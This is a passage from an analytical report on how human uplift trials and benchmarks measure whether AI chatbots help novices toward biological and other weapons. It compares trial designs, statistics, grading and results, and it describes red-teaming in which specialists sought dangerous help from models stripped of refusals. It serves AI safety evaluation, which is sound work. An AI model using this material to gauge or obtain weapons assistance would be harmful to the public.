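where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

With groups of that size, the measured difference typically strays from the true one by about 1.8 points (its *standard error*). A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, to be significant. The true difference is 5 points, so the measured one will exceed 3.5 about 80% of the time. If the researchers test only for improvement, they need about 340 people in each group.

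| Controls succeed | Model group succeeds | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | about 430 |
| 25% | 50% | 2 | 55 |
| 8% | 22% | 2.75 | about 100 |
| 20% | 22% | 1.1 | about 6,500 |

Doubling a low success rate is much harder to detect than doubling a high one. The last two rows use the invented company from the discussion of baselines, where 22% of novices succeed with the new model. Comparing that model with a world without generative AI would take about 100 people per group. Comparing it with the chatbots already on sale would take about 6,500, far more than anyone has recruited for a trial of this kind. A developer that chooses a present-day baseline may therefore be unable to recruit enough people to measure the difference.

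Researchers have to guess the success rates before they can work out how many people to recruit. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per group would have a 90% chance of detecting. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for controls and 27% for the chatbot group. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes among the controls, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

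Recruiting more people costs money and can also create risk. OpenAI kept its trial to 100 people partly because each new participant learns something about biological threats. It acknowledged that, with 25 people in each of four groups, it could detect only very large effects.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

A statistically insignificant result may mean that the model has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. An interval helps to distinguish these by giving the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. In the laboratory trial, the uplift ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The chatbots might have cut novices' success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half, but a fivefold increase is well outside the interval.

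Researchers can narrow an interval by using more of the data. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. For a typical task of this type, they estimated a ratio of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that the chatbots helped. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another.

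A confidence interval can also show that an apparently clear result is uncertain. Anthropic tested groups of eight to ten people and reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the group using Claude Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the ratio has a rough 95% interval from 1.8 to 3.6. That interval includes the limit of 2.8, which supports Anthropic's decision not to treat 2.53 as safely below it.

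Some trials were unlikely to find uplift because the control group did so well that a model had little room to improve on it. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on the fairly basic procedures.

### Who has to prove what

A developer can require proof of uplift before it adds safeguards, or proof that uplift is acceptably small before it leaves them out. Suppose it accepts a gain of up to 10 percentage points in the success rate, and runs a trial with 100 people per group. In the trial, 10% of the control group and 15% of the group with the model succeed, a gain of 5 points with a 95% interval from −4 to 14. If the developer requires proof of uplift, it adds no safeguards, because the interval includes zero. If it requires proof that uplift is acceptable, it adds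 them, because the interval extends past 10.

Now suppose the trial has 1,000 people per group and gives the same success rates. The interval narrows to between 2 and 8 points. The developer has shown both that the model gives uplift and that the uplift is acceptable, which reverses both decisions. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards does better with a small trial under the first rule and a large one under the second. This is a good reason to prefer the second rule, at least when developers run their own trials.

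Gupta and colleagues place the burden of proof on showing uplift, which they count as material only if a difference is statistically significant and covers at least a tenth of the scale. The same measure must meet both criteria for plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and again for plans that they revised with it. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The size requirement can also exclude large ratios, since a rise from 1% to 9% in the estimated chance of a successful attack would not count. In practice, the team was more cautious than the rule required and added protections where results merely approached the threshold.

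Anthropic placed the burden of proof on showing safety when it applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Most of its tests were "rule-out" evaluations, meant to establish that a model was below a threshold. But ruling out a small effect can take thousands of participants when few people succeed at the task, so harmless models may also end up with safeguards.

A developer can also make a trial less likely to miss a real effect by raising the significance level. OpenAI argued in 2024 that standard statistical methods aim to prevent false alarms, while missing a real risk could do far more harm. With 75 people per group, a trial has about a 21% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. At a 20% level the chance is about 45%, but one in five trials of a model that provides no uplift would then show a significant difference.

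### Grading without rewarding fluency

Graders who know which participants had a chatbot may mark them differently, so researchers usually hide this from them. Hong and colleagues had two coordinators collect laboratory samples and mix those from both groups before assessment. The source of written work is harder to hide because chatbots have a recognisable style. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with chatbots averaged 38 words longer than those from controls and more often included step-by-step lists. An experienced grader could guess a participant's group from the answer. Researchers could test for this by asking graders to guess and checking how often they are right.

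Style can also raise scores directly. In OpenAI's trial, people with GPT-4 scored slightly higher for completeness, but they also tended to write longer answers. OpenAI suggests that people using only the internet may have found the same details without writing them all down. Some of the measured gain may reflect how much people wrote down rather than what they learned. In separate work that rated a model's answers without any human comparison, Ackerman and colleagues asked experts to judge completeness regardless of accuracy, so a thorough but entirely wrong answer can score well.

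The rubric determines how many marks a plausible but broken plan gets. If each step earns one mark, a ten-step plan with the second step missing scores 9 out of 10. OpenAI's accuracy rubric was stricter, because anyone who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. Under a rule like that, the same plan might score 1. Chatbots readily supply text for all ten steps, so a rubric that only adds up marks will tend to favour the people who use them. Partial credit is safer where there is a fixed answer. On questions with several correct options, Zhang and colleagues counted how many ticks a person would have to add or remove to get the right answer, so eloquence could not raise the score.

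Experts also disagree. Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical and two operational experts score each plan independently, and brought in another expert when scores differed by 3 or more on an 11-point scale. OpenAI had a second expert confirm the first one's scores, which is a weaker check because the second may defer to the first.

### What to settle before the trial begins

Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can usually find one that suits them. OpenAI compared five outcomes on five tasks for both experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. At the 5% level, a model that gave no uplift would produce two or three significant results by chance. OpenAI used a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and none of its results remained significant. But it notes that the gain in accuracy would have been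 significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, so it could have reported a significant uplift from the same answers if it had named that as its single outcome in advance.

The result also depends on which participants are counted. Among all 153 people in the laboratory trial, 69% of the chatbot group and 55% of controls succeeded at growing cells, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues had committed to using the full group for their main analysis, so they could not pick the more striking result.

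After the trial, the researchers cut the yield required for one task to a fifth of the original, because they could give participants only small amounts of a key material. They also replaced a planned statistical test that was unsuitable for so few successes. They made both changes before they knew which results belonged to which group, so they could not choose whichever version favoured one group.

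Keeping tasks and rubrics stable would also make trials of successive models easier to compare. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes practitioners' early efforts to build standard task libraries and evaluation systems with numbered versions. When Deloitte updated its rubric, Anthropic gave a figure for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the new version so that readers could compare it with the Claude 4 models.

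A developer should also write down its decision rule in advance, including the largest acceptable uplift and what it will do if the interval extends past that limit. A pilot with only controls would then show whether the rule can work. If the controls average 25%, the developer can discard a fivefold threshold before recruiting for the main trial, because reaching it would take an average of 125%.

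## What controlled trials have found, and against which baseline

Controlled trials of AI help with biology have produced uplift ratios from 0.79, meaning slightly less success with a model than without one, to more than 5. Different baselines explain little of this range, because the controls in nearly every trial could use the internet of the time but not chatbots. The tasks, scoring and models varied much more.

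### Two early trials with no clear effect

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published an exercise in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. The researchers randomly assigned some teams to use only the internet and others to use a language model from the summer of 2023 as well. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues, who summarise the exercise, give a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models had made no difference, a gap at least as large would still have appeared by chance in nearly two-thirds of such exercises. But with only 15 teams, the researchers could easily have missed a substantial effect.

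OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams in its GPT-4 trial, published in January 2024. The 50 experts had doctorates and laboratory experience, and the 50 students had taken at least one university biology course. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the five tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save time. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift".

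Only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. They may have gained more because their model refused less, so their larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from the same model. OpenAI also turned off tools, such as web browsing, that it acknowledges could have made GPT-4 considerably more useful.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the reassuring conclusion. According to *Uplift*, an article in the newsletter Generative AI for Curious People, he focused on one task, in which four of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4 and one of 25 did without it. He argued that even one team building a pathogen as deadly as COVID would be very serious.

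Marcus was right that a non-significant result from groups of 25 does not prove safety, but his figures are also weak evidence of danger. If GPT-4 had no effect and five of the 50 experts would have succeeded anyway, at least four of those five would land in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time. He also picked this result from ten comparisons (five tasks for each of two kinds of participant), among which a few such gaps are likely. "Success" meant a high mark for a written answer, which is far short of making a working pathogen.

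### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has run several controlled trials in which people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, describes the trial for the Claude 4 models. Anthropic hired the participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. Controls had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

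Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model. Controls averaged 25% of the marks, so the Sonnet group must have averaged about 42%, compared with 63% for the Opus group. Anthropic also reports that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than controls.

The gap between Opus and Sonnet is good evidence that the choice of model matters. Both groups had the same task, rubric and controls, so those can't explain it. Even with groups this small, a 20-point gap would rarely arise by chance if individual scores in both groups had a standard deviation of about 13 points, which is one way to read Anthropic's reported margins for the Opus group.

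Anthropic contrasts its findings with RAND's and attributes the difference to better models. This is plausible, since RAND's models were about two years older. But RAND's participants worked in teams and for much longer than OpenAI's five-hour sessions, and the two projects graded plans differently. Repeating the RAND exercise with newer models would separate the effect of the model from these other differences.

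As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, which was 18 months old. Most of these developers were therefore releasing models without a recent human uplift trial.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic's eight-person pilot was one of two small tests of practical work before the main laboratory trial. In the other, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Gupta and colleagues compared five people with AI to five without. They report a trend in favour of AI, but their pilot was too small to confirm it.

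The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. They were novices at laboratory work, but half came from biology-related fields. About a third came from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and other subjects.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no human guidance beyond safety training. They had to work out how to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from its genetic code. The chatbot group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous content. New models became available during the trial, including GPT-5 in August.

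People with chatbots were slightly less likely than controls to complete the core sequence (5.2% against 6.6%), an uplift ratio of 0.79. For growing cells alone, the ratio was 1.25, and people with chatbots needed fewer attempts.

The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The ratio is above 1 because the estimate also draws on the other tasks, and the chatbot group did better on four of the five. The more widely quoted figure of about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) is a prediction for a task of the same type that nobody in the trial attempted.

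The upper limit of 2.62 is just below 2.8, the ratio under which Anthropic had judged risk acceptable when it released Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic chose 2.8 for a whole attempt at a weapon, while the trial's estimate covers separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, so the result does not show that the chatbots of 2025 passed Anthropic's test. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because more skilled users or better tools could raise uplift.

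Participants sent the chatbots an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images for the models to examine. But those who used the chatbots more were not detectably better at growing cells, and the group thought the chatbots were helping less in the eighth week than in the second.

The chatbots gave workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As a result, people with chatbots submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

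The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum had an interest in the result because its members include the companies whose chatbots the researchers tested. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Neither funder had authority over the design, the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed and analysed the results did not know which group each participant was in. These precautions leave little room for a funder to influence the findings.

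### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects in tasks that participants could do at a computer. The ten people who answered the written questions came from fields such as English and philosophy. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and worked on longer design and coding problems, usually one each. The longest took up to 13 hours.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, but the results on four of the tasks show large differences between them.

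| Task | Controls' average score | With chatbots | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Questions on laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| Designing DNA fragments by computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The last task is the one for which everyone had the source paper from the start.

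Chatbots working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On questions about molecular biology, chatbots alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%, so the novices would have done better by copying the chatbots' answers. The measured uplift therefore probably understates how much the same models could help someone who trusted them more, at least on questions of this kind.

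There are reasons to be cautious about the precise figures. The written results come from only ten people, however many questions each answered. Zhang and colleagues alternated these participants between conditions in a fixed pattern instead of assigning them at random. Some participants had worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have been better at using chatbots than most novices.

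The research team included staff from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, and from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. SecureBio had built several of the tests to reveal dangerous knowledge in AI models. This doesn't bias the comparison between groups, but the questions may suit chatbots unusually well as a result.

### Writing a plan and improving one

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest planning trial, with a reported 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. Most of the team worked at Amazon, and the rest were weapons specialists at the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The team tested an unnamed model before its release and told participants only that it was called FarSite.

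Each participant planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group wrote plans in a six-hour session with the model. Two other groups did the same with a traditional search engine, and one of these returned for a four-hour session to revise its plans with the model. This gave the researchers two measures:

- *Generative uplift* is the average score of plans written with the model minus the average score of plans written without it.
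- *Revisionist uplift* is the average score of revised plans minus the average score of the same people's original plans.

The distinction matters because in at least one of the four domains, both changes were statistically significant but went in opposite directions. A trial that measured only one would have missed this. Gupta and colleagues don't establish a cause, but a model might, for example, give a useful outline to someone starting from nothing and distract someone who already has a sound plan.

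The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans, where the model particularly improved the technical content. The model also improved the non-scientific parts of existing chemical plans, such as avoiding detection, but not enough to meet the study's criteria. Biological plans raised the least concern of the four types.

Expert ratings show the same pattern. Experts judged the model's instructions to be at least as good as an expert's for 19% of biological plans, compared with 69% of chemical and 68% of radiological plans.

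The researchers used the success rate of past plots as a second baseline. Experts estimated each plan's chance of delivering a weapon, and the researchers compared the average with the share of real plots that had got that far. Radiological plans averaged 23%, well above the historical rate of 7% (three of 42 plots). Biological plans averaged 7%, well below the historical rate of 26% (23 of 89 plots had led to the use of an agent). The radiological plans' average would also have fallen below that biological baseline.

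Passing this test therefore depends partly on how rarely earlier attackers succeeded. A comparison with real plotters is also harder to interpret than one with a control group, because the plotters had whatever skills, money and accomplices they could find, while the participants had a fictional budget and one day. The uplift finding is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing people who did the same exercise under similar conditions.

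### A trial with another chatbot as the baseline

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a planning trial with a present-day baseline. Ten people used Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The trial compares Beam with a model that attackers could already download, so it leaves out any help that both models give.

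The trial had only ten people per group. If their scores varied as much as those of Anthropic's participants appear to have, the true difference between the groups would have to be about 16 points out of 100 for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The two models probably differed less than that in what they could teach about dangerous biology. In tests without human users, Reflection AI found that Beam correctly answered 61% of questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, and Kimi K3 60%. On virology troubleshooting, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%. Kimi K3 did better on general molecular biology, with 59.3% to Beam's 48.5%. A trial of this size can therefore rule out a large advantage for Beam, but not a modest one.

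### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers express their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the laboratory trial's non-significant result with the figure of 4.16 from the computer-based trial, and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital work. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the laboratory trial's odds ratio for growing cells is about 1.8.

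The gap shrinks further when measured in percentage points. Chatbots raised the share of people who could grow cells by 13.5 points and average accuracy on the computer-based problems by about 12 points. The uplift ratios, 1.25 and about 3.5, differ so much because 55% of controls could already grow cells, while controls on the computer-based problems got only about 5% of answers right.

This doesn't explain why chatbots made no measurable difference to completion of the core laboratory sequence. A person answering a written question can pass on what the chatbot says, and Zhang and colleagues found that deferring to the models was associated with better scores. In the laboratory, somebody has to handle the cells, notice that they look unhealthy and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

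When people with chatbots in the computer-based trial said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average. A confident wrong answer loses the marks for only one test question, but the same mistake in a laboratory can ruin every later step of an experiment and waste a week.

The difference between computer and laboratory work does not fully explain when chatbots help. The laboratory participants had particular trouble choosing the right fragments for DNA assembly, which they could have done on a computer. Yet in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, chatbots using models from the same period greatly improved scores on a DNA design task. The participants in that task could program, so they could ask a chatbot for code and run it, which is a more reliable way to handle long sequences than having the chatbot type them out. This probably explains the different results, and if so,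 the user's skills may matter as much as whether the task is physical.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology might also gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell-growing results and found no sign that prior experience of biology or chatbots changed the effect, although a trial of 153 people could detect only a large difference between subgroups.

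Newer models explain part of the change over time. The two trials with models from 2023 found no clear effect, while Anthropic found a large one in 2025. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2024 trial of Claude 3, in which Anthropic compared three groups with a total of 30 experts and found no significant uplift. (Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe Anthropic's assessment of that model as having no control group, so this result deserves little weight.)

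Differences in model generation can't explain why the laboratory and computer-based trials had different results, because participants in both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They also don't explain why Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology with a pre-release model, when Anthropic had reported an uplift ratio of 2.53 the year before.

The design of those two planning trials may explain more. Gupta and colleagues gave everyone a sample plan and a form listing the stages of an attack, and facilitators checked that each plan was complete before accepting it. Controls therefore got some of the structure that a chatbot would otherwise have supplied. Graders were also told not to penalise brief notes if the writer could probably have added the details with more time, which would reduce the advantage of a chatbot's longer answers.

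The trials also differed in time and scoring. Anthropic's participants had up to two days, so those with Claude had longer to question it and correct their plans. Anthropic reported a ratio of average marks, while Gupta and colleagues applied a strict rule, which a model could fail even if it improved plans a little.

The results also become outdated quickly. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the chatbots averaged 41% by themselves on questions about human pathogens. On a 2026 version of the same test, all 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored at least 48%. The two versions may differ in difficulty, and higher scores don't guarantee more uplift. But trials with models from 2025 are poor evidence that later models provide little uplift.

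### No trial used the tools of 2021

No control group in these trials was limited to the tools of 2021. Except at Reflection AI, researchers compared people who had a model with people who had the web as it was during the trial, but no chatbots. A developer that cites one of those comparisons to show that a model falls below OpenAI's "High" threshold is using a no-generative-AI baseline instead of a fixed-date one.

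Substituting the laboratory controls for 2021 novices could bias the result in either direction, because the controls had four more years of papers and videos but could not post questions online. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the controls' 6.6% completion rate for the core sequence can't serve as an estimate for 2021.

The controls in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial came closest to an official fixed-date baseline, the "2023-level online resources" in Anthropic's former policy. They used the web at about the end of 2023. If OpenAI still has the tasks and rubric, it could give the same tasks to people with a current model and compare their scores with those of the old control group. This would be weaker than a randomised trial, because the new participants might differ from the old ones in ability and experience, but it would be more direct evidence about a 2023 baseline than any trial that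 recruits its controls today.

The trials also differ in which AI effect they measure. Hong and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, let participants combine models from several companies, so their results measure the effect of generative AI as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave their treatment groups one model, while their control groups had none, so their results include help that another company's model could also have provided.

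The table below covers the trials whose controls worked without AI, except for the two small laboratory pilots.

| Trial and models | Participants | Controls could use | Task and time | Result (95% interval, where available) | Run or funded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024), models of summer 2023 | 15 teams | Internet | Attack plans, over a longer period than OpenAI's trial | No significant difference (p = 0.64) | RAND |
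| OpenAI (2024), GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students | Internet without generative AI | Five written tasks, up to 5 hours | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant | OpenAI |
| Anthropic (2025), Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Basic internet resources | Acquisition plan, up to 2 days | Ratio of average marks 2.53 (roughly 1.8 to 3.6, if the reported margins are standard deviations) | Anthropic |
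| Hong and colleagues (2026), leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices | Internet without chatbots, posting or messaging | Laboratory tasks, 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks | Core sequence 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62); typical task 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026), leading models of 2025 | 57 novices | Internet without chatbots | Eight sets of computer-based problems, up to 13 hours for the longest | Accuracy up from about 5% to just over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley |
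| Gupta and colleagues (2026), unnamed pre-release model | 527 people with limited training | Traditional search engine | Attack plans, 6 hours, plus 4 hours of revision for one group | Material uplift confirmed for radiological plans only | Amazon and Nemesys Insights |

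## Judging uplift when no comparison was run

Most new models are released without a human trial of their own. In 2024, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about making a biological threat using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reported no such comparison for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It mentioned earlier laboratory studies but relied mainly on four sets of questions that the model answered alone.

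Trials are slow, and developers now release models quickly. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues worked for eight weeks, while Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises its system cards, lists three new models for September 2026 and a fourth for October (Anthropic, 2026). Developers therefore compare a model's test scores with those of experts, ask specialists to try the model, or check it against their own earlier models. None of these comparisons is with a novice who lacks the model.

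### Scores set against experts

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known of these tests. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A person or model gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio writes in its *2025 in Review* that its tests are meant to capture abilities that matter for real misuse, "not just textbook knowledge". Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

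OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 322-question version of this test and three other tests. ProtocolQA tests knowledge of how to fix errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. A set of 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work. OpenAI set an "indicative threshold" for each test and treats a score above it as a sign of High capability.

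| Test | Where OpenAI's mark comes from | Mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
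| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four tests, but it would fail one of them, the tacit-knowledge test, if OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers. OpenAI counts them as correct so that a model trained to refuse won't look ignorant, and it describes the result as a conservative upper bound. Astra's scores on this test are equivalent to 38 right answers and 16 refusals out of 60. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, left refusals out. By that method Astra would have scored 86% (38 of 44), which is still above the passing mark.

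The result also depends on the choice of experts. The 80% pass mark on the tacit-knowledge set is the score of a panel whose members' errors partly cancel out. A year earlier, OpenAI had also reported the 80th percentile of individual experts on this test, which was 63%. Astra would have narrowly passed at 63% without any adjustment for refusals. On TroubleshootingBench, the scores of two or three people largely determine the pass mark because there were only 12 experts.

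### From a high score to a dangerous novice

OpenAI's High threshold asks whether a novice with the model can do what she could not have done with the tools of 2021. The scores show that the model answers certain questions better than most experts. To get from one to the other, a reader has to accept five further claims:

1. The questions cover the knowledge that actually holds novices back.
2. A novice can get equally good answers out of the model, and can tell when it is wrong.
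3. She can carry out the advice in a laboratory.
4. Help with separate problems adds up to a complete threat.
5. She could not have got as far with the tools of 2021.

OpenAI hypothesizes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. That is plausible, but a test question about troubleshooting may not resemble the problems a novice runs into. Epoch AI points out that the errors in ProtocolQA's protocols are artificial, and that an attacker could look up the correct published procedure.

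The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives some direct evidence on whether novices can get good answers out of a model. On its molecular biology questions, novices with chatbots were only about half as accurate as the chatbots alone. These novices had the questions written out for them, whereas a beginner whose cells are dying would first have to work out what to ask.

The eight-week laboratory trial showed that acting on the advice is harder still. A novice also needs every step to work, so help with most steps may not be enough.

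The tests come closest to a counterfactual baseline in their choice of questions. SecureBio's questions are supposed to have answers that people can't find online, and TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that are not on the internet. This keeps a model from getting credit for answers a search engine could supply, but it accounts only for the particular question asked. A novice in 2021 might have avoided the problem by choosing an easier procedure, or solved it by trial and error over several months, and test scores don't reflect either possibility.

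A model's score alone does not determine its uplift, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model gives the right fix for 60% of laboratory problems, a novice describes the problem well enough half the time, and she carries out the fix properly two times out of three. She then solves 20% of her problems (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67). The uplift is 5 percentage points if she would have solved 15% of them with the tools of 2021, but 18 points if she would have solved 2%.

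### Why a bad score is more informative than a good one

Critics conclude that developers are not measuring their own written threshold. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise accounts of how models would increase the risk of physical harm, and for tests with clear control variables and more realistic conditions. A question set has no control group. Epoch AI reviewed eight AI companies' biological risk tests in June 2025 and found that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

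Defenders of the tests reply that the tests can still show that a model falls below a threshold. If a test is clearly easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work, and a model clearly fails it, then the model can't guide a novice either. Epoch AI accepts this reasoning and says that poor results are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are "highly ambiguous".

The argument is sound, but it applies only while models fail the tests. In September 2024, OpenAI cited three multiple-choice tests when it concluded that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices with weapons. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, o1-preview scored 81%, slightly above the roughly 79% that human experts scored using Google. A model that matches experts on a test hasn't clearly failed it, so this result could not support OpenAI's conclusion.

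An expert-level mark is also unsuitable for ruling out uplift, because a model can score below experts and still outperform novices. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices without chatbots scored about 5% on virology troubleshooting. A model that scored 20% would fall below both the average virologist and OpenAI's mark of 31%, but its score would be four times the novices'. Similarly, Astra scored well below the 80th percentile of scientists with doctorates on ProtocolQA, but this is little evidence about whether it could help someone who has never run the procedure.

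Passing is also less informative than it was. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and is considering retiring both. A SecureBio speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* described many of the field's tests as "pretty much saturated" and stressed how uncertain everyone still is about what models can actually do.

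A high score still makes uplift more plausible, though it doesn't show how large the uplift is. When a chatbot outscores virologists on problems drawn from laboratory experience, there is good reason to think chatbots can do more than repeat textbooks. Epoch AI gives the virology test more weight than the others for this reason.

### Specialists who have to imagine the novice

In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model. Experts who do this can judge whole conversations, which grading against an answer key would miss. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that had no refusal training. They rated how much it would help users at different levels and compared it with other models and resources they knew.

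The specialists have to imagine the baseline. Each pictures a beginner with the model and the same beginner without it, then estimates the difference. The "models and resources" they were familiar with presumably included other chatbots, so their baseline was probably close to a present-day one, whereas the threshold refers to 2021. Nobody can check whether all seven specialists imagined the same baseline.

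Expertise can bias the estimate in either direction. A specialist may underestimate how much a beginner gains from an explanation that seems obvious to her, or overestimate it because she knows what to ask and gets unusually good answers. The seven gave a fairly mixed verdict on the threshold, which concerns novices. They thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience and judgement, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. They also warned that the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

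Red-teaming suits the threshold for novel weapons better. For that threshold, Anthropic asks whether a model can stand in for a scarce, world-leading specialist, and such specialists can judge that from experience. Red-teamers found that Claude Opus 5.5 struggled to produce genuinely new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users outside the relevant field did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

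Developers can also ask experts about the technology as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biologists and biosecurity specialists, most of them with doctorates, along with people who had done well in forecasting tournaments. The experts expected the near-term abilities of language models to increase biological risk. A forecast like this covers things that no trial can, such as whether anyone will attempt an attack, but it is a summary of opinions about the disputed evidence.

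### The previous model as the baseline

Developers now base much of their case on comparing a new model with an old one. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on thorough searches of the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The agent did no better than o3 on 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed. These results indicate that the agent had improved mainly at finding and combining sources, but they don't show what either model adds to a novice's own efforts.

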